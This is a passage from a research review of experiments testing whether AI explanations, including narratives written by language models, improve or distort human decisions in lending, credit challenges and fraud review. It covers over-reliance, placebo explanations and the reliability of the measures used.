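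The experiment did not measure the illusion directly, which would have required participants to rate their understanding, try to explain or predict the AI's decisions, and then rate their understanding again. Participants who gave higher ratings for understanding, trust and the usefulness of the explanations also tended to over-rely on the AI more, which is some evidence for the illusion. But this is a correlation, and people who are trusting by nature might both give higher ratings and over-rely more.

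Other results fit the illusion less well. The GPT-4 group's trust ratings, which covered how easy the AI was to understand and predict, tended to be lower than those of the other groups with explanations, though not significantly. If a false sense of understanding caused this group's extra over-reliance, it should have rated the AI especially high on both. He and colleagues state in their abstract that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but neither difference was significant in their tests.

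The GPT-4 group did score worst on a more objective measure of understanding, which compared the three items participants called most important for their own decision with the items that had the largest SHAP values. The test is questionable, because someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score.

A second experiment with the same public loan data also suggests that how well people feel they understand an explanation is a poor guide to its usefulness. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 lay people judged eight applications, three of them with wrong AI predictions. The explanations were charts and tables. A SHAP chart did not significantly improve accuracy. Another group saw counterfactual explanations, which were three altered versions of the application that the AI would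 have decided differently. Participants rated these as harder to understand than the SHAP chart. Yet in an unplanned analysis, counterfactual explanations were associated with a wider gap between how often people followed right predictions and how often they followed wrong ones.

The AI's stated confidence mattered more in this experiment. High confidence multiplied the odds that participants would follow a prediction by about 3.4, even though the researchers had chosen cases in which half of the confident predictions were wrong.

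### Spotting errors in credit decisions

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, studied explanations from the borrower's side. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being each of five credit card applicants. Participants saw each applicant's details, the lender's decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had helped the lender decide. They then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for each correct judgement.

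The explanations were tables inside a short message from the lender, not narratives. The first version listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants. The second listed only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The third gave both kinds of information, but only for the items used, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

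| | All data | Items used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a rejection based on incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged a rejection based on a single item | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged a rejection that ignored relevant items | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Participants accepted the two correct decisions more than 90% of the time with every version, so the versions differed only in how well people spotted errors. Showing how the algorithm reached its decision helped people slightly when the error was a wrong entry, which they could check against the applicant's details, but made them worse at spotting errors in the algorithm's reasoning.

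FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the messages. In one, the lender rejects an applicant who earns £180,000 a year because of one debt collection account. People who were shown only the items used saw a table with one row, for that account. They could therefore see the flaw, that the algorithm had considered nothing else, but they challenged the decision less often than people who could not tell which items it had used. Also showing the rule, which rejects anyone with at least one such account, lowered the share of challenges by another 12 percentage points.

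This is a problem for the error-spotting prediction. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants checked whether the lender had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense. Another possible reason is that only the first version's table included income, showing the applicant's £180,000 beside an average of £43,166. The income figures cannot explain the effect of adding the rule, because the third and fourth versions differed only in the rule.

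The participants who saw how the algorithm had decided were more confident but made more mistakes. This looks like the illusion of explanatory depth, but they did know more about the algorithm in one respect. About 84% could name its most important item, compared with 67% of those who saw all the data. They may have mistakenly assumed that knowing how a decision was made was enough to judge whether it was right.

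Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any version was better than none. It also had only one case for each type of error. The two reasoning errors counted as errors only under the researchers' own estimates of who would miss a payment, so someone who thinks a lender may reasonably refuse people with a recent debt collection account would count as mistaken. The applicant in the hardest case earned £280,000 but had a late payment and was using 80% of their credit limit, so it is not surprising that people disagreed about the rejection.

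### Expected profit as a reason

A lender may care more about money than about which inputs influenced a prediction. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which 121 lay people decided whether to fund loans on a peer-to-peer platform, where individuals lend to each other. One group saw only the AI's recommendation, a second also saw how important each input was to the model in general, and a third saw the predicted financial return of each choice. The AI was right about eight of the twelve loans.

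Participants followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation, 62.5% when they saw the importance of the inputs, and 70.9% when they saw predicted returns. The increase with predicted returns was not significant (p = 0.14), so it is only an early sign of over-reliance. Participants also followed correct recommendations slightly more often (about 84% compared with 80%), and overall accuracy stayed at about 66%.

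A plausible reason for such an effect is that the model recommends whichever choice has the better predicted return, so the figures support its recommendation even when it is wrong. A person who reads that a loan would lose money learns little beyond the recommendation itself, but now has a loss to avoid. Consistent with this, most of the extra reliance came from advice not to lend. For loans with a negative predicted return, participants followed the advice 81% of the time with an explanation and 71% without one, though this difference was also not clearly significant (p = 0.08).

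### Choosing not to know

All of these experiments showed people explanations, but a loan officer at work may be able to skip them. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied when people choose to look at explanations. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and their answers could determine who received real loans of $10,000. According to *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), 2,512 people from an online panel reviewed pairs of unemployed applicants. The AI put one applicant's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk applicant, or override it and approve both.

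About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports that people whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the scores but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

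Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. A person who earns more when loans are repaid has a reason not to find out that the AI penalises applicants for their race or gender, because knowing this would make the profitable choice uncomfortable. The effect faded when the researchers presented the explanation as purely financial or hid the applicants' demographics. Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the study's registered plan, describes a version that replaced race and gender with whether the applicant's phone number was odd or even. If people had only wanted to save time, the bonus should have had the same effect in that version.

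The explanations could also turn people against the AI's advice. When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised an applicant's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to switch to treating the two applicants equally. The published figures imply a rise from about 18% to 26%. Beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not account for this change, so participants seem to have objected to the AI's reasons without doubting its predictions.

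This runs against the persuasion prediction, but overriding the AI in this experiment meant giving up some expected profit to treat applicants equally, rather than correcting a wrong prediction. Whether that was the better decision depends on how one weighs fairness against repayment. The result also depended on the explanation naming race and gender, because readers would have had nothing to object to in a narrative that mentioned only an applicant's "overall profile."

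People may also fail to see when an explanation would be useful. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants to predict whether a past borrower had repaid, and to say how much they would pay for an explanation of the AI's "high risk" label. The label might have been due to a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate, which is less worrying than losing a job. This made the explanation more valuable, because if it showed that the gap had caused the label, participants now had a reason to discount the label.

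Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning. This matters for the error-spotting prediction because an expert who doesn't realise they can combine an AI's reasons with their own knowledge may never open the explanation.

### What each experiment could measure

These experiments made little use of data on whether borrowers repaid. The public data that He and colleagues used records whether a loan request was granted, so an answer counted as right if it matched the decision of a past lender, who may have been mistaken. Jakubik and colleagues relied on a model's estimate of which choice would be more profitable. Only in Chan's second experiment were participants asked about actual repayment, and that experiment measured demand for explanations, not how people respond to wrong advice.

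| | Group without an explanation | Right and wrong cases | Standard for a right answer | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes | 7 and 3 | A past lender's decision | Reliance on right and wrong advice |
| Belton and colleagues | No | 2 and 3 | The researchers' estimate of missed payments | Challenges to wrong decisions |
| Jakubik and colleagues | Yes | 8 and 4 | A model's estimate of returns | Reliance on right and wrong advice |
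| Chan, loan decisions | Yes | Not separated | None | Looking at explanations, overriding the AI |

Only the first and third of these experiments can show how much an explanation increases over-reliance compared with a prediction alone, and only the first included text written by a language model. A loan officer who has seen many loans fail might be less swayed by a weak reason than these participants were, or might read it less carefully on a busy day.

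Chan's results also suggest that explanations would change fewer decisions at work than in the other experiments. The experiment by He and colleagues, for example, required participants who used a chatbot to view at least two explanations for every loan. If fewer than half of loan officers opened an optional explanation, and those who did responded as the rest would have, its average effect on reliance would be less than half as large as if every officer had viewed it, whether it helped or misled them.

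## Loan officers and fraud analysts at work

Lay people made the simulated loan decisions. No experiment was found in which loan officers, auditors or financial advisers made decisions both with and without written AI rationales, though the literature on auditing and financial advice is large and may contain one. The closest study is *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), in which loan professionals read a summary of each application and two written explanations, one from a small language model and one from a version with further training. They chose the explanation they preferred, so the study doesn't show whether either one would have led to better loans.

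Other studies of finance professionals tested changes other than the explanation. At a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice from a banker who used the AI (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*). Costello, Down and Mehta gave some of 428 lenders more freedom to depart from a credit model's recommendations and found that this reduced credit risk. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) reports that loan underwriters can make better decisions when they see a simplified AI prediction, even though it contains less information. Hoong and Dreyfuss registered a follow-up with 200 to 300 loan specialists but have posted no results.

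The experiments that did vary explanations used lists of factors.

### Loan evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, report a field experiment in which evaluators judged loan applications alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Tian Lu describes this rationale in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* as key signals or highlighted factors, which suggests a list rather than prose.

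The university's article says that loan officers did better when encouraged to evaluate the AI critically. According to Lu, however, the researchers did this by showing some evaluators the algorithm's signals, and they did not test the effect of telling people to disagree.

Final decisions were better than those made by the evaluators or the algorithm alone, counting both correct approvals and correct rejections. Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, adds that the rationale increased this gain when evaluators had rich information but reduced it when they had limited information. The university's interview does not mention this reduction. A plausible reason for the reduction is that evaluators who know little about an applicant cannot check the algorithm's reasons and can only be swayed by them.

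Lu told Arizona State University that the rationale hardly changed how often evaluators overruled the algorithm but helped them better choose when to do so. The error-spotting prediction implies this result. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gain came from correcting its few mistakes, and disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and to do so when they should, if the factors it listed contradicted its recommendation. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant but list mostly favourable factors, such as a steady salary and low debts. An evaluator can see that something is wrong without knowing how the algorithm works. A language model that turned the same list into a coherent paragraph might hide the contradiction, so prose explanations may not have the same benefit.

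Lu reports that evaluators rejected fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more applicants who later defaulted. Lu considers this fairer because a wrongful rejection harms someone who would have repaid. The abstract and the interview give no default rates, so they don't show how much the lender or the applicants gained.

In a related experiment, *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did no better than the algorithm when they had only extensive information or only its explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the algorithm alone, and gender gaps shrank. Lu and Zhang suggest that the combination led evaluators to reconsider the case and connect new details with ones they had overlooked. The two experiments share two authors and much of their design, so their agreement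 is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### Three fraud analysts and an unrealistic sample

In an earlier experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's system approves payments with a low risk score, declines those with a high one, and leaves the uncertain ones to the analysts.

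The analysts first saw only the payment details, then also the model's score, and finally the score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six most influential inputs in plain words, with red for those that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it. The lists came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which are feature attribution methods.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Accuracy if 15% of payments were fraudulent (implied) | Seconds per payment |
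|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 77% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and SHAP list | 59.7% | 79% | 45.7 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter list | 56.5% | 78% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and LIME list | 58.6% | 80% | 50.3 |

The analysts were most accurate without any AI. The score made them faster but 11 percentage points less accurate. The three lists each recovered 6 to 9 of those points, though none of these gains was statistically significant on its own. Pooling the results for the three lists gives a gain of about 7 points over the score alone, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 15. Some of this gain could be due to practice, because the stages always came in the same order.

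Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those that analysts normally review. The analysts caught only 25% to 36% of the frauds, so the high share of fraud lowered their accuracy. The third column recalculates accuracy for a sample with 15% fraud, leaving the analysts' published rates of catching fraud and blocking genuine payments unchanged. Accuracy would then be higher with each of the three lists than with the payment details alone.

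Jesus and colleagues also found that one input appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations. Explanations that look almost the same for every payment do little to help an analyst tell payments apart. This may be why the analysts liked LIME least.

### The same analysts under working conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, brought back the same three analysts and gave them payments they hadn't seen. This time 15% were fraudulent. Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The main outcome was lost revenue instead of accuracy. Each display covered 500 payments.

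The researchers added two placebo explanations. One listed randomly chosen inputs, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the purchase time.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per payment | Passed to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With SHAP list | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
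| With TreeInterpreter list | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| With LIME list | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With random list | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant list | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

The score now raised accuracy by almost 6 points and saved 28 seconds per payment. The researchers counted ten extra minutes for each payment passed to a senior analyst, so about 22 of the 28 seconds came from fewer referrals. Compared with the score alone, none of the real explanations significantly improved accuracy or reduced lost revenue, and they added 6 to 16 seconds per payment. The placebo lists led to similar decisions.

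The analysts still felt more confident with explanations. They gave their decisions the highest confidence rating 24% of the time with the score alone and 27% to 36% of the time with a real explanation. They rated the quality of their information much lower with the placebo lists, so they apparently noticed that these lists were poor. Their performance hardly changed, however, possibly because they saw the placebos last and had already learned to ignore the lists.

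Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the same signals as the analysts. If so, listing those signals would tell analysts little they didn't already know. The loan evaluators, by contrast, benefited from the algorithm's reasons when they also had rich information about the applicant.

In interviews, one analyst said they stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, while another said they checked them carefully. The analysts wanted more context, such as whether the highlighted factors matched their team's past decisions. Unlike at work, they received no feedback on their mistakes during the experiment. With feedback, they might have learned to use the lists better over time.

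Three people are too few to represent fraud analysts in general, although they were all the analysts available at the partner organisation. The experiment also cannot rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The analysts reviewed only about 75 frauds with each display, and caught 37 with the score alone and 29 with the LIME list. This difference was not statistically significant, but it would matter to a retailer if it were real.

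### When fewer mistakes cost more

The retailer loses more from a missed fraud than from blocking a genuine purchase of the same value. After a fraud, it loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraudsters. Amarasinghe and colleagues put the total cost at three times the payment. For a genuine payment that an analyst blocks, the researchers assume a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases are worth three times the current one. The expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment.

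Suppose that analysts review 1,000 payments of $100 each, of which 150 are fraudulent. The error rates from the experiment would give these results:

| | Score only | Score and LIME list |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds missed | 76 | 92 |
| Genuine payments blocked | 102 | 68 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 84% |
| Cost of missed frauds ($300 each) | $22,800 | $27,600 |
| Cost of blocked payments ($80 each) | $8,160 | $5,440 |
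| Total cost | $30,960 | $33,040 |

With the LIME list, the analysts made 18 fewer mistakes but cost the retailer $2,080 more. They blocked 34 fewer genuine payments but missed 16 more frauds, and each missed fraud cost 3.75 times as much as a blocked payment. The list would have saved money only if that ratio were below about 2.1. It mainly made the analysts more willing to approve payments, and barely changed how well they distinguished fraud from genuine payments (a signal detection *d′* of 1.12, compared with 1.16 for the score alone).

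The researchers express the loss as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. Each genuine payment counts for four times its value, once for the sale and three times for the customer's future purchases. The losses are 9.1% and 9.7% in the example, and were 8.9% and 11.6% in the experiment. They differ partly because real payments vary in value and a few large frauds can dominate the total. The weights are rough, since the researchers could not measure how often a blocked customer pays with another card.

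Whether the AI helped therefore depends on the outcome measured. The score reduced accuracy in 2021 but improved it in 2022, and it made the analysts faster both times. Explanations slowed them down in 2022 but increased their confidence. Neither the score nor the explanations had a detectable effect on lost revenue.

### Rare frauds and unseen repayments

Filling half of a sample with fraud reduces the number of payments analysts have to review. Detecting a ten-point change takes roughly 385 frauds per display, which means reviewing 770 payments in a balanced sample but nearly 2,600 at a realistic 15% fraud rate. Researchers can adjust the accuracy figures afterwards, as in the table for the 2021 experiment, but they can't undo any effect on the analysts, who may become more suspicious when they keep finding fraud.

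A lender learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years, and only if it grants the loan. *Rise of the Machines*, a study of a large US car lender, followed about 2 million applications that the lender randomly assigned to a machine or to human underwriters. Only 140,000 of the applications led to loans, so for about 93% of them the lender could never learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

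These missing outcomes can make a harmful explanation look helpful. Suppose loan officers approve 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 80 of those 800 default, a rate of 10%. If a persuasive explanation had led the officers to reject 50 more people, of whom 10 would have defaulted and 40 would have repaid, the default rate would have been 70 out of 750, or 9.3%. The lender would see the lower default rate but would not know that it had lost 40 good customers.

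An experiment can use past loans whose outcomes are known. But a previous lender approved all of those borrowers, so they are probably safer than typical applicants. Lending to a random sample of people who would normally be rejected gives better evidence but leads to more defaults.

Without such data, researchers have to make assumptions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI produces a report with a recommendation and proposed loan terms. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and decides. Every officer received a report, so the study cannot show what the report's contents contributed to the decisions.

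The AI had advised against 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. To judge the officers' contribution, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each approved loan with an estimate of the profit under the AI's advice. The officers' decisions earned less on average, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they did better than the AI in 52% of cases. This comparison leaves out everyone the officers rejected. It also depends on what the company would have done with money it did not lend, but the conclusions did not change when the researchers assumed that this money earned the average interest rate on other loans.

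Officers added more value when they used information that is hard to record in a database, such as support from the borrower's family or the circumstances behind a lawsuit. They added less when applications were complex and when they were probably tired. The first finding is consistent with the idea that experts can correct an AI when they have information it lacks, but the study is observational, and officers may have gathered more of this information for loans that were already promising.

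### Narratives in live use

Both fraud experiments took place before language models made written explanations easy to produce. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system now in use that looks for money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. At first, analysts received a SHAP chart with each alert, but they found it slow to read and had to know the model's technical names for its inputs. The developers then added a paragraph written by a language model. An analyst might read that incoming money had suddenly risen compared with the account's usual level, instead of seeing a coded ratio.

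The analysts said they could decide sooner whether an alert needed investigation. The paragraphs give some of the context that analysts in the 2022 experiment had asked for. But those analysts also felt more confident with explanations that only slowed them down, so favourable feedback can't replace a timed comparison using known frauds.

Developers have also tested such systems without measuring their effect on analysts. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) reviews language models that investigate fraud and write up the results. One evaluation covered 500 credit card investigations and measured whether the system found the evidence, whether its reasoning was consistent and how much text it processed. The review recommends that evaluations also cover usefulness to analysts and the risk of automation bias.

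Loan evaluators also read AI-written text from applicants. Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, describes a field experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. When 15% to 30% of applicants had used a language model, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without an increase in defaults. Applications became harder to tell apart when 60% to 75% of applicants had used one, and evaluators then put in less effort and made worse decisions. The result suggests that professionals may read less carefully when everything they receive is similarly polished, although these texts did not explain an AI's advice.

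Written explanations of credit risk can also misstate the basis for the risk model's prediction. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports an audit of a service whose language model receives the borrower's details, the predicted risk of default and the four strongest factors. The prompt states whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, yet the audit found narratives that reversed a factor's effect. The prompt also requires a recommendation, so a loan officer may read advice that did not come from the risk model.

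## Is it the content of the text or its presence?

Developers keep adding narratives partly because readers like them. In a survey by Martens and colleagues, 66 lay people found the narratives convincing in 93% of their ratings. The narratives could be convincing because they give readers information they can use, or just because a prediction looks better founded with a fluent reason attached. If readers are responding only to the presence of text, it will make wrong predictions look as sound as right ones.

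### What readers say about narratives

The 93% comes from a yes-or-no question about one narrative at a time, so it doesn't show that people preferred narratives to SHAP charts. In the paper's sample question, readers also learn that the prediction was correct, so they have nothing to decide about the advice. One of the printed narratives describes a loan applicant as living in his own house, although the data list him as renting. A reader could easily miss this error.

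A separate survey tested 68 lay people's comprehension by asking them to pick the sentence that best summed up why an applicant had received a good or poor credit assessment. With a narrative, 84% chose correctly, compared with 34% with a SHAP chart. This question suited narratives because the prompt required each one to end with a summary. Each question was also about a different applicant, so the narrative and the chart being compared described different people. On two further questions, narratives scored 16 and 6 percentage points higher, but the 6-point difference was not significant.

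The same people then decided on a loan as if they worked for the bank. They made the same decision as the model 44% of the time with either format. In this small test, people understood the model better without following it more, which counts slightly against the persuasion prediction. But the survey had no repayment data, so we can't tell whether anyone decided better. People's impressions of speed were also unreliable. About 72% favoured the narratives for speed, although answering took 11% longer with them (not a significant difference).

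Another of the team's surveys came closer to separating the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. Lay people wrote a short explanation of why an AI had misclassified a photograph, then compared it with one by GPT-4. In one version, but not the other, the researchers told GPT-4 which part of the photograph changed the AI's answer when blurred. When the AI mistook a lighthouse for a missile, for example, the explanation written with this information cited a cloud that might resemble a missile's trail, while the one written without it cited the lighthouse's long shape. Only the cloud was known to have affected the classification. Yet 67% of respondents found the explanations written without the information at least as convincing as their own, compared with 75% for those written with it.

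### Understanding, trust and fifteen seconds of reading

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, reported a larger test of readers' impressions. They showed 128 people from an online panel seven charts and heat maps that explained AI predictions, once alone and once with a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, participants rated how much they agreed that they understood the model and trusted its prediction. Adding the text raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

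The researchers then estimated how much of the gain in trust came from the gain in understanding. Participants whose understanding rating rose by one point more than average tended to raise their trust rating by about 0.68 points more. Multiplying 0.68 by the average gain in understanding, 0.35 points, gives 0.24, nearly the whole gain in trust. This is consistent with people trusting a model more because they understand it better. But each person gave both ratings on the same page, so a general good impression could have raised both. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create only an illusion of understanding.

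The evidence for a gain in trust also depends on people having seen both versions. Half of the participants saw all the charts without text first, and the other half saw them with text first. In a comparison of only the version each participant saw first, the gain in understanding was still 0.35 points, but the gain in trust fell to 0.10 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.32). The trust estimate is imprecise and compatible with the main result. However, participants who saw both versions could compare them and may have guessed which one the researchers favoured.

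The time people spent on the page suggests that many did not read the text carefully. The biggest gain in understanding, 0.53 points, was for a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Most adults would need at least 40 seconds to read its text of almost 200 words. Half of the participants left the page within 15 seconds, which included the time they took to give ratings, and the median time was slightly lower than without the text. Some may have picked out the one line they needed, that yellow marks the important areas. Others may have felt better informed just because an explanation was there. The text also reports that such heat maps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system whatever the map shows. The gain in trust was 0.21 points when the two scenarios whose texts contained favourable figures like these were excluded.

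Participants made no decisions in this experiment, and the researchers did not compare ratings for right and wrong predictions. The results therefore cannot show whether a rise in trust was deserved.

### Neutral and persuasive wording

Marusich and colleagues measured decisions in their experiment with neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive texts. Neutral text made lay people follow GPT-4o's predictions more often (p = 0.03), but much of the increase apparently came from following wrong predictions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.44).

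The accuracy result does not rule out a small benefit. If the text made people follow both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, and the AI were right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. With about 1,600 decisions per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 points or more.

Reliance tapered off when the text was extremely persuasive, most likely because readers recognised it as a sales pitch. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising and accuracy to fall. They had prompted GPT-4o to write these texts in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One text presents a 28-year-old manager as "a beacon of success and prosperity", and another dismisses any doubt about a student as "a baseless attack". Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could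 see that wrong predictions came with enthusiastic texts too. They took much longer to decide with these texts, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen. This could reflect suspicion or confusion.

The versions differed in layout and content as well as wording. For the same manager, the neutral text is a numbered list of six factors, while the other two are written in paragraphs. The neutral text doesn't mention her race or sex, but the mildly persuasive text adds that being white may bring her advantages, and the extreme one uses her race and sex as an argument. Any difference in their effects could come from tone, layout or the reasons themselves.

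The neutral text wasn't very neutral either. GPT-4o had to give its answer before explaining it, so every version supported that answer. The manager works only 28 hours a week, which counts against a high income, but in the neutral text GPT-4o explained this away with bonuses and stock options. Livelier wording may add little to a text that already supports the prediction this thoroughly. Text that gave both sides might work differently.

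If tone hardly matters and any text raises reliance, the increase could come mostly from the presence of text rather than its content. Testing this requires a text without useful reasons, which Marusich and colleagues did not include.

### Placebo explanations

Drug trials give the comparison group an inert pill because taking a pill can itself make people feel better. A placebo explanation has the same purpose. Comparing a placebo text with no text measures the effect of presence, and comparing a real text with a placebo measures the effect of content. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews similar comparisons of sham and working computer systems. In one, buttons that gave people only an illusion of control over their social media content still increased their sense of control and their trust.

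The idea of a placebo explanation goes back to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. Sometimes the person gave an empty reason, such as needing to make copies. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the experiments showed that people accept less informative excuses when the inconvenience is small. They notice when no reason is given, but consider a reason's content carefully only if something prompts them to.

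This suggests that placebo explanations should work best when little is at stake. A panel member guessing a stranger's income may accept any explanation, while a surgeon ordering blood has more reason to read what it says. The three fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment did rate placebo lists as poor information, but their decisions were about as good with placebo lists as with real ones.

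*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested placebo text on about 100 online workers who solved chess puzzles. During practice, a simulated AI assistant recommended a move after each mistake. One group saw only the move. A second group also read a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read a useful reason, such as that the pawn attacks the king and rook at once. The researchers wrote all the explanations. Everyone then solved further puzzles without help.

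| Average puzzle score | No explanation | Placebo | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with recommendations | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test, without help | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

A higher score means fewer moves and less time. A test score of 0.129 corresponds to solving a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds, and 0.102 to two moves and 48 seconds. The placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations during practice, but significantly worse than the group with useful explanations on the test. The three groups' ratings of the assistant and its explanations did not differ significantly, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference in test performance.

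In their abstract, Shymanski and colleagues go further and propose that almost any explanation raises satisfaction. In their experiment, however, people who read placebo explanations were no more satisfied than people who read none. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. They do cite a small 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues of a nutrition app, in which placebo explanations raised trust about as much as real ones.

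The test scores are also less reliable than they look. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, very slow or full of errors, which left 20 to 25 people per group. If useful explanations affected who finished, the remaining groups are not comparable. The gain over no explanation was also not statistically significant.

### An experiment without people

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used placebo text written by a language model from SHAP values, the kind most relevant here. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made all 2,730 judgements, with no human participants. The same two models had written the texts. The researchers told the models to answer as someone with a limited background in machine learning.

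The predictions were of a French household's weekly electricity use. In every condition, the models received the prediction and its inputs, such as consumption in the previous seven weeks, and nearly always the SHAP values too. Some conditions added a text of up to six bullet points. Four of the five experiments compared answers with and without it:

| Task | Right without text | Right with text |
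|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the prediction is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Say how changed inputs would alter the prediction | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five examples, with or without text | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a prediction based on normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a prediction based on distorted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Text did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, but the data are too imprecise to show that it had no effect. On the first task, the odds of a right answer with text could have been anywhere from about half to one and a half times the odds without it. Lukassen and colleagues had decided to call an effect negligible only if the probability that it lay within a narrow range around zero was at least 95%. In their first three experiments, this probability was never above 45%.

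In the fifth experiment, the placebo test, the models again estimated the size of the error. The placebo was a real explanation, but of a different week's prediction.

| | No text | Real text | Placebo text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Confidence, both models (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Confidence, GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |
| Confidence, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |

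Confidence was higher with real text than without text (p = 0.002), and the increase with placebo text was borderline significant (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between real and placebo text (p = 0.12). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raises confidence.

The breakdown by model makes this doubtful. GPT-4o's average confidence did not change with real text. DeepSeek-R1's rose by 0.28 points with real text and by 0.09 with the placebo, so the content may have made a difference for that model. In the first task, adding text to the same information raised average confidence from 3.81 to 3.92, which was not significant. Adding SHAP values and figures on the model's past accuracy, without any text, raised it much more, from 3.33 to 3.81.

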